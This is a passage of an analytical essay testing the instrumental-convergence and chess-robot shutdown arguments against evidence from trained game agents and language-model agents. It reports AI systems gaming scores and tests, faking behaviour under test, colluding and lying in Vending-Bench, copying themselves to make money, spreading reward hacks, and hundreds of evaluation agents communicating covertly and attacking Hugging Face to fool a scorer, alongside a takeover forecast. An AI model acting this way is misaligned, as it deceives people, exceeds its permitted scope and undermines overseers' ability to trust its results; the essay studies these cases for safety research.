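A result like this is only about the model. Sugden argues that applying it to the real world takes an inductive leap, which no deduction can replace. The leap is more justified if the result is robust, meaning that it still holds when the model's details change. Sugden expects Schelling's result to hold if the squares are replaced with triangles or hexagons. The shutdown result holds if chess is replaced with making paperclips or calculating digits of pi, but not if the system's goal covers a single game instead of all future games. Whether it applies to real AI therefore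 depends much more on whether real systems have similarly long-term goals than on whether they play chess.

Sugden also wants a model to describe a world that could be real, as a realistic novel does. A novel's characters may be invented, but they have to behave consistently. He considers it a fault if a model's agents are brilliant in one context and dim in another for no good reason. Müller and Cannon in effect find this fault in the chess robot, and Häggström replies that the robot behaves consistently.

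*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) divides toy models by whether they belong to a well-confirmed theory. A model of one planet orbiting the Sun ignores the other planets, but we can add them using Newtonian mechanics, so the model can explain how the planet actually moves. Schelling's segregation model doesn't belong to such a theory. It explains only how segregation could arise, and we can't use it to determine whether segregation in Chicago arose that way.

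Like Schelling's coins, the chess robot thought experiment can explain how a harmless goal might lead to harm without predicting that it will. It relies on expected utility theory, which is precise, but nobody has confirmed that the theory describes trained neural networks in the way that Newton's laws describe planets.

Reutlinger and colleagues think such models are also useful for teaching and as starting points for better ones. In one simple model of incomes, random pairs of people pool all their money and divide it at random. When researchers later let people keep some money as savings, the model matched real incomes more closely.

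But more realism can make a model harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 simulated people, using real data on their ages, backgrounds and work histories. Reutlinger and colleagues think it gives researchers less understanding than Schelling's coins do, because it is too complex to grasp. A model that met all of Kovarik and colleagues' conditions might also be too complex to grasp, even if a computer could solve it, so we could learn that people died out in the model without learning why.

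### Studying the parts separately

Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge that the question may be divisible into independent parts, each of which could be studied with a manageable model. Some existing models can serve this purpose. An agent can strip a place for resources in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's universe of regions, and evade restrictions in Armstrong's gridworld, but neither model allows both. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) tries to connect several parts in one argument. It argues from known sources of error in machine learning, which prevent trained systems from meeting their objectives exactly, through Goodhart's law to instrumental convergence.

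The philosopher Uskali Mäki offers some support for studying one part at a time. He thinks Schelling's model isolates a real causal connection by neutralising other influences, such as income differences and zoning, much as a laboratory experiment would. But even if each toy model isolates something real, we still have to combine the results. Sugden discusses John Stuart Mill's idea that separate causes add up, as forces do in mechanics, and finds it implausible as a general rule for economics.

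It is doubtful for AI too. In the shutdown arithmetic, the robot resisted its owner when its chance of success was 60% but not when it was 40%. Suppose it starts at 40% and could reach 60% by acquiring more computing power. A model that includes only the switch would show the robot submitting, and a model that includes only computing power would show it collecting computers. A model must include both to show the robot acquiring enough computing power to resist its owner.

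Kovarik and colleagues also concede that a world too complex for proofs can still be a good place for experiments, because researchers can put an agent in it and observe what the agent does. This concession is probably the most useful in practice.

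## What trained game players turn out to pursue

Researchers have long tested trained agents in video games, mostly to see how well they play. Some of these experiments also bear on the first factual question dividing the two sides, which is whether training on a game gives a program a goal, and if so, which one.

### A boat race and its score

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for finishing the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had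 just reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

Suppose a course has 30 targets worth 10 points each, so a boat that finishes the race gets at most 300 points. A boat that hits three targets every ten seconds reaches 300 points in 100 seconds and can keep scoring. DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards an aim to make the aim easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that the agent loses as much for moving away from the finish as it gains for moving towards it, so going in a circle earns nothing.

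The boat illustrates Wiener's worry about rules that define victory badly. It shows less about what the agent was pursuing, because an agent that sought points would behave the same way as one that had only learned to circle in that lagoon.

### Flaws that became part of the game

Even when winning is clearly defined, a trained program can win in unexpected ways. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, which repeatedly makes random changes to many copies of a program and keeps the copies that score best. The network won many games by immediately choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

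*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains this story and 31 others from researchers who evolve programs. In another, a system for repairing faulty software scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

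The tic-tac-toe player actually did something close to what the imaginary chess program did when its wide search used up the computer's memory. It only ever chose squares, as critics who say that a game player's goal ends at the edge of the game would expect. But in practice, a move is "inside" the game if the computer accepts it and scores the result, even if the move wins by crashing other programs. The network had no information about memory or its opponents' code. Evolution kept the move because it won, regardless of why it won.

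Selection can even produce behaviour that looks like deceiving an overseer. Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant separately and eliminated any that copied faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying when they received them, although nothing suggests that they had a plan or any model of Ofria.

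Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found two more tricks in Q\*bert, an arcade game about a character who jumps between platforms. In each round of training, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network and combined the best 50 to start the next round. One of the resulting players completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game did not move on to the second level, and the score rose to nearly a million. The previous record was about 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. But the trick failed in 22 of 30 test games, which all used the same network and differed only in their starting conditions. This looks more like a habit that happened to raise the score than like knowledge of a bug.

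The other Q\*bert player repeatedly jumped to its death to lure an enemy after it, which earned it points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that it lost a life each time but earned enough points to get a new one, whereas Lehman and colleagues write that the game failed to count the death. Slime Mold Time Mold's humorous essay *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* mentions an agent that kills itself at the end of the first level of Road Runner to avoid losing in the second, and a program that pauses Tetris forever to avoid losing. The essay proposes, as a joke, that we build machines that want to die.

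These players show that a trained player has no general tendency to stay alive. It may avoid death, seek it or stop the game altogether, depending on how the game keeps score. This doesn't refute Turner's theorem about Pac-Man, where death ends the game for good.

### The coin at the end of the level

The boat and the Q\*bert players earned high scores for behavior nobody had intended to reward. Training can also go wrong when the score is exactly right.

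*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple game for testing how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

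This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a situation unlike its training but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, which scored well on a bad measure, the CoinRun agent had a good measure and scored badly on it once the coin had moved. During training, getting the coin and getting to the end had always happened together, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The three utility functions that fit every legal game of chess presented the same problem, but only as a thought experiment. Langosco and colleagues changed the game and found out which of the possible goals their agents had learned.

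They also give a formal way to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares two explanations of the path τ that a program takes. One is that the program is an agent pursuing some reward function *R*. The other is that it is a "device" *d*, which follows some rule without aiming at anything:

*p*(τ, agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), summed over reward functions

*p*(τ, device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*), summed over devices

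Here η is the weight given in advance to each reward function or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the program gets little reward in the new environment but its behaviour is, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. In a small gridworld, a program that went reliably to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, compared with only about 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point changed. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger worlds, so for CoinRun itself the researchers relied on observing the agents' behaviour.

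Counting coins doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing them, because an agent running to the right often passes through the coin by accident. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may mean only that the standard agent was better at surviving.

A surprisingly small change to the training levels can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did much better if just 2% of the levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level and then went after coins anywhere at all. Varying the position helped less in a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large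 area. Designers also have to know which two things their training has failed to separate, which is obvious for a coin and a wall but could be hard to notice in a system that does many kinds of work.

### Means that outlive their purpose

Reaching the end wall was not quite the CoinRun agent's real goal either. Its network, like AlphaZero's, had two outputs, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the character stood next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. Langosco and colleagues then built levels where the character could walk through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going through it every time, away from the place that the critic rated highest. The critic had learned to value the end wall as a stand-in for the coin, while the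 actor had learned a stand-in for reaching the wall. An agent like this doesn't have one utility function that determines everything it does, as the chess robot is supposed to.

Another of their experiments is closer to the argument about instrumental goals. An agent in a maze collected keys to open chests, and it earned a reward only for opening a chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it then spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

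Collecting keys began as a means and became something the agent did for its own sake. The chess robot, by contrast, would protect itself only while this helped it win. If training can turn means into ends, a machine might protect itself even when it had nothing left to win. It might equally come to value something harmless, such as keys. We can't predict which from Omohundro's argument, because it covers only what is useful for a goal the machine already has.

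### How researchers look for a plan

A game player can run to the right out of simple habit, without a plan. Researchers have to look inside its network to find out whether it chooses moves because of where they lead.

When a network processes a position, each of its layers produces a large set of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as a move the program will make later. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. But the network may not use it, and the probe might be computing some of the answer itself. To check the probe's contribution, researchers can train another probe on a network with random parameters and see how much worse it does.

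In an intervention, the researchers go further by changing some of the activations while the network is running and checking whether its behaviour changes as they predicted. If it does, the information in those activations affects what the network does. Together, the two methods can establish that a network has a plan and acts on it, but they don't necessarily reveal its final goal, because different goals can lead to the same plan.

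### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a human-written search procedure that looks ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and asked whether the network had learned to look ahead by itself. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker one could not. The best line in each puzzle is at least three moves long, starting with Leela's move, the opponent's reply, and Leela's next move.

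A probe on the activations could identify the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a random network. For the intervention, the researchers altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the altered board and copied the resulting activations into its run on the original board, one square at a time. Replacing the activations for the third move's landing square was equivalent, on average, to cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, was equivalent, on average, to cutting it from 50% to about 37%.

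This is strong evidence that Leela's network considers a future move when choosing the present one, at least in these puzzles, which were unusually hard. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't say whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

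A chess network can find a winning move in an earlier layer and still play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations from Leela's intermediate layers into its final output stage to see which move each layer would have produced. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right answer and the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the last layers favoured quieter moves that protected Leela's own king or reduced the opponent's threats. When the researchers shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

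In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. As in CoinRun, the system's actions did not match its evaluations. Sandmann and colleagues also found that the training procedure would have favoured the correct move almost every time, so the network had most likely not encountered such positions in training. With enough search, the full program finds the winning moves. The single-minded pursuit of victory that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in Stockfish may therefore come in good part from the search that people add, and networks may learn it less reliably on their own.

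### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have studied a type of network that learns Sokoban from rewards alone, without a built-in search or model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays a box-pushing game. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. The predictions formed connected routes across the board from boxes to targets. Some routes changed after running into an obstacle, and the predictions became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a longer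 one, and altered the activations so that the network represented the longer route as its plan. When they altered the most effective layer, the agent walked the longer way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of attempts for walking and 4.1% for pushing.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) described part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Certain groups of activations, called path channels, record the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few moves, which allows a different route to form. Erasing what 37 randomly chosen path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share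 of levels solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 channels of other kinds.

These results support part of what Yudkowsky and Soares argue, that training a system to succeed can produce planning that nobody programmed. Sokoban is a favourable case, though, because an agent that doesn't plan will fail many levels. Researchers also understand the network's plans better than how it chooses them. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted how boxes would move up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but found no place where the network compared the values of rival plans. They don't rule out that they missed it.

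Their network also had a habit that resembles one of Omohundro's drives. Each step in a level slightly reduces its reward, yet it often walks in circles before making a push that it can't undo. It gets another round of computation with every step, and its plan changes 60% faster while it is circling. When the researchers retrained it with a slightly smaller penalty for standing still, it stood still for more of this time, but the total number of these steps stayed the same. The network was giving up a little reward for more computation, as the chess robot would. But it could get more computation only by spending extra time in the level it was playing, and training had rewarded the delay because it led to more solved puzzles. None of the activations that the researchers deciphered represents the computer that runs the network, or anything else outside the warehouse.

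## How general AI agents behave when given ordinary tasks

General agents built on language models, unlike the Sokoban network, know a good deal about computers, owners and off switches. In 2026 they also became very good at unfamiliar games.

The ARC-AGI-3 test gives players a series of small video games without instructions, and they must work out the controls, rules and aim by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general reasoning, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) that people could solve all the games and that leading models scored under 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's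 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The gap between the two scores comes from the harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by The Next Web, describes a harness as the software that controls a model's tools and memory. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, so it can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them.

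These results suggest that general agents lack some of the protection that AlphaZero's narrowness gave. AlphaZero would have needed more training to find a use for the engineer's button, which took processor time from other programs. A model that can work out unlabelled controls could probably work out that button too. Whether it would press the button depends on its goal, and ARC-AGI-3 reveals little about that, because models usually score well by playing well. In 2025, Palisade Research found that some language models facing a strong chess program tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent.

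Longer tasks are more informative because they give an agent more room to misbehave. An agent that misbehaves may have a final goal of its own, or it may have learned in training to chase scores. It may also be following its instructions too literally, or imitating people or other agents. The cause matters because an owner can rewrite bad instructions in a minute but can't change a final goal that way.

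### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built Vending-Bench to test whether an agent could run a small business for a long time. The agent manages a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying a daily fee. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a full simulated year, includes suppliers who act against the agent's interests, and averages each model's result over five runs.

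The agents of early 2025 behaved little like a chess robot. In Andon Labs' original experiments, every model failed in some runs, often because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. One agent decided that it had closed the business, saw that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI. That year Anthropic, which develops Claude, also let Claude run a small real shop in its office. Claude lost money, partly because it gave customers discounts when they asked and sold some goods for less than it had paid, which an agent set on profit would probably not have done.

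By 2026 the agents could keep the business going, but they behaved worse. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the first model to pass the test reliably. The model avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with its rivals. Futurism reports that in a version where several agents run machines at the same location, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this some simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors that badly needed stock.

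Andon Labs found that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, had largely given up such tactics, but its successor, Claude Fable 5, returned to them. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist. It was the only one of three models in a head-to-head contest to propose fixing prices, and in the company's other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices.

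That summer, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents emailed one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than either rival, and made threats in business emails. It finished with a record average balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

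A single aim can explain why the same agents both make agreements and break them. Suppose two agents run competing vending machines, each buys water at $1 a bottle, and customers buy 100 bottles a day in total. If both agents charge $3 and split the sales equally, each earns 50 × $2 = $100 a day. If one drops its price to $2.50 and sells 90 of the bottles, it earns 90 × $1.50 = $135, while the other earns $20. An agent that aims only to increase its balance therefore has a reason to propose the agreement and, until its rival reacts, a reason to cheat on it.

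Fable 5's plan to control its competitor fits Omohundro's argument most closely, because control over a rival is useful only for what it brings in later, and nobody had asked for it. The pursuit of money isn't evidence of instrumental goals here, since Vending-Bench measures success in money.

The instructions probably explain much of this conduct. Andon Labs had told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. That is about as close as ordinary language can get to a chess robot's utility function. A human manager would usually understand that "whatever it takes" excludes lying to customers. A model might also learn this limit from human writing, but the same writing describes cartels, invented rival bids and suppliers who squeeze their customers. An agent that needs to make money can find all these tactics there without deriving them from its goal.

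The instructions can't fully explain this behavior, because models given much the same task behaved differently, and Opus 4.8 behaved better than the models before and after it. Something in their training must also matter. Some agents may also have suspected they were in a simulation and lied because they saw it as part of the game, like bluffing in poker. That would make the results less alarming, but only if the agents could reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

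None of this shows that the models have profit as a final goal, which would persist even if their instructions changed. We would have much better evidence of such a goal if Andon Labs asked the same agents to run the machine at cost for a charity and they still built up cash and formed cartels.

### Copying oneself to make money

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by Yufei He and colleagues, tested models for instrumental goals more directly. They built a set of test tasks, called InstrumentalEval, to compare models trained heavily on rewards for results, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on people's ratings of their answers. They expected the first kind to be more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In some of their early experiments, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

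Omohundro predicted this step for the chess robot. But language models' training data includes writing about that robot, or at least about many machines like it. A model that copies itself may have inferred that copies would earn more, or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story. The comparison between types of training helps a little to separate these explanations, because both types of model learned from such stories. A stronger test would use a task whose useful instrumental step appears in no story.

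### Cheating that spreads between agents

Imitation is easier to study when the researcher controls what agents can imitate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Sumer Vaid, of Harvard Business School, gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. He forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents deliberately wrote code that gave the wrong answer.

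In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. The table gives results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task alone, with a notice that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted | 44% |
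| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label and no notice about acceptance | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had almost always rejected it | 34% |

When the agents worked alone, 93% of them did not pass the test. Cheating was not hard, and in the experiment where Vaid examined this, every agent that cheated wrote its own code for it. An agent with the final goal of passing tests would have cheated when alone, so a fixed desire to pass does not explain why the agents cheated when they were not alone.

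One of the two explanations Vaid considers is that the word "accepted" works as permission. A single sentence about acceptance raised cheating among agents that had seen no cheat, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause of a model's choice, so Vaid puts more trust in the experiments that changed only the label. He also trained a probe on a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to detect a statement that cheating was allowed. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant having explicit permission, agents scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels, but the uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap.

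The other explanation is that agents learned a working method from the record, where every honest solution had failed and the cheat had worked. This would explain why many agents cheated after seeing a cheat with no label or a bad one. The two explanations are compatible, and judging from the figures, both seem partly right.

Unlike the chess robot, which would keep its goal from one game to the next, the agents also mostly stopped cheating when their surroundings changed. Vaid gave some agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with nothing in the record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see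 the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

A developer can therefore test a model by itself, find that it rarely cheats, and learn little about how it will behave in a team. Warnings from honest agents helped, but timing mattered. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it had already been recorded as accepted.

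The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no agent could honestly finish. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where honest effort usually makes progress.

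### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents started such cheating without anyone planting it, with consequences outside the test. OpenAI was running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to show that it could exploit a specific software flaw. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began communicating, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

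These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, with access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part in the attack. But of the 533 that had been in the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

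Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents hoped to find out at Hugging Face how the automated scorer worked. Cotra had assumed they were after the answers, but they already had a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks. They believed the scorer would also check how they had got it and disqualify them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the investigation under the same title, writes that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer in order to trick it. Some wanted solutions to specific tasks, or access and equipment that the whole group could use.

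They got into Hugging Face's systems, but as far as the investigators could see, they had not found a general way to fool the scorer by July 13, when the attack ended.

In some respects this resembles the thought experiment more closely than anything else trained agents have done. Hundreds of agents with different tasks converged on one instrumental goal because the same scorer determined whether each of them passed. They looked for information and access far outside their tasks. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical but carried on, just as the chess robot was supposed to understand its owner's wishes but give them no weight.

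The agents' aim was different, though. The goal of Omohundro's robot is to win games, so it would gain nothing from a false record of victories. The agents tried to get a pass from the scorer, whether or not they had done what the task required. They were closer to another robot Omohundro considered, whose utility is the number on its own counter, a design he hoped could be avoided. This suggests a habit of chasing scores, which training on scores might well produce.

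But a habit of chasing one's own score can't explain everything either, because some agents gave up their own chances of passing to help the rest. They ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, or ended their runs early to get information for the others. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and an experiment would eliminate that chance but raise the chances of 600 other agents by a tenth of a percentage point each. An agent that values only its own pass should refuse, because it would lose 0.01 expected passes, while one that values every agent's pass equally should volunteer, because the group would gain 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59. Agents looking for volunteers often approached those with little left to lose, but a purely selfish agent would still have had no reason to volunteer.

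Omohundro expected every copy of the chess robot to protect itself. Bostrom's view fits these agents better: software that is easy to duplicate has little need to preserve any one copy. But the agents had different tasks, and helping another agent pass did not help an agent with its own task. METR found that many were generally inclined to help their "peers". They may have learned this from human writing about loyalty and shared effort, or training may have rewarded it.

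The instructions contributed less than they did in Vending-Bench. OpenAI had asked each agent to exploit one piece of software, but nobody had told them to attack a company. Imitation and encouragement clearly played a part once the attack was under way, much as they did in Vaid's teams. The effect of training is the main unknown. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%. OpenAI has said that agents had been communicating without permission during training since May, so training could have rewarded the habit before the evaluation began. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

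Cotra thinks the incident is more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, and thinks such a group could recruit more capable models until it controlled the company. One reader of her essay described the incident more plainly, saying that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and found that communicating, hiding things and influencing the scorer helped.

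The plainer description seems to me to describe July accurately, but it doesn't answer Cotra, because the argument about the chess robot has always been that trying very hard is enough. A better reason to doubt Cotra's forecast is that the agents' goals were short-term. They were trying to pass an evaluation that would soon end, and some willingly ended their own runs. Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Cotra's forecast requires agents with goals that extend well beyond a test. The incident doesn't show that such agents are coming, but it does show that agents can do considerable damage while pursuing a short-term goal.

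### Minsky's machine and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In an older example than the chess machine, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* pairs his example with the paperclip maximiser because the two machines have unrelated final goals but the same instrumental goal. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, which credits Minsky only tentatively, describes a version in which the machine turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium" (matter arranged to compute) and exterminates humanity in the process.

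The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. For most of the time the story has been told, a machine that could prove the hypothesis and one that could consume the Earth were both imaginary. In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to try to prove it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a longstanding result on a related problem.

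On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

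*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the work, which describes a collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked together in a simple setting, and he guided the work to a similar situation for the full problem. Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related advance, to November 16. He said in his announcement, which the Associated Press covered in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, that the work produced more than 250,000 pages.

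That is a lot of computing, but far less than a planet's worth. The proof therefore weakens one detail of Minsky's story. If a machine can finish the job in weeks on existing computers, rebuilding the Earth first would only delay it, just as hoarding resources would delay Gallow's quart of milk. A machine that didn't know how hard the problem was might still gather resources as a precaution.

A game-playing superintelligence might also carry on after succeeding. The Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof after a day of checking. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. People were satisfied with that and had other things to do. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which has no other goals, would have built another checker to reduce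 the remaining doubt.

The proof refutes the view that only a single-minded maximiser could solve such a problem. As far as Alpöge's account shows, the aim was his, and Claude worked on it with him. But Minsky's story was about a machine whose only goal was to prove the hypothesis, and nobody has built such a machine. He did not claim that every machine able to prove it would consume the Earth.

In another way, the proof makes the story more relevant, because the ability the story imagined now exists. Yudkowsky, in a reaction quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. *Understanding AI* allows for this, but also for models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views concern how far the ability will spread. Minsky's question was what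 a machine with that ability would do if its only goal were the proof, and a proof found by a mathematician and his assistant doesn't answer it.
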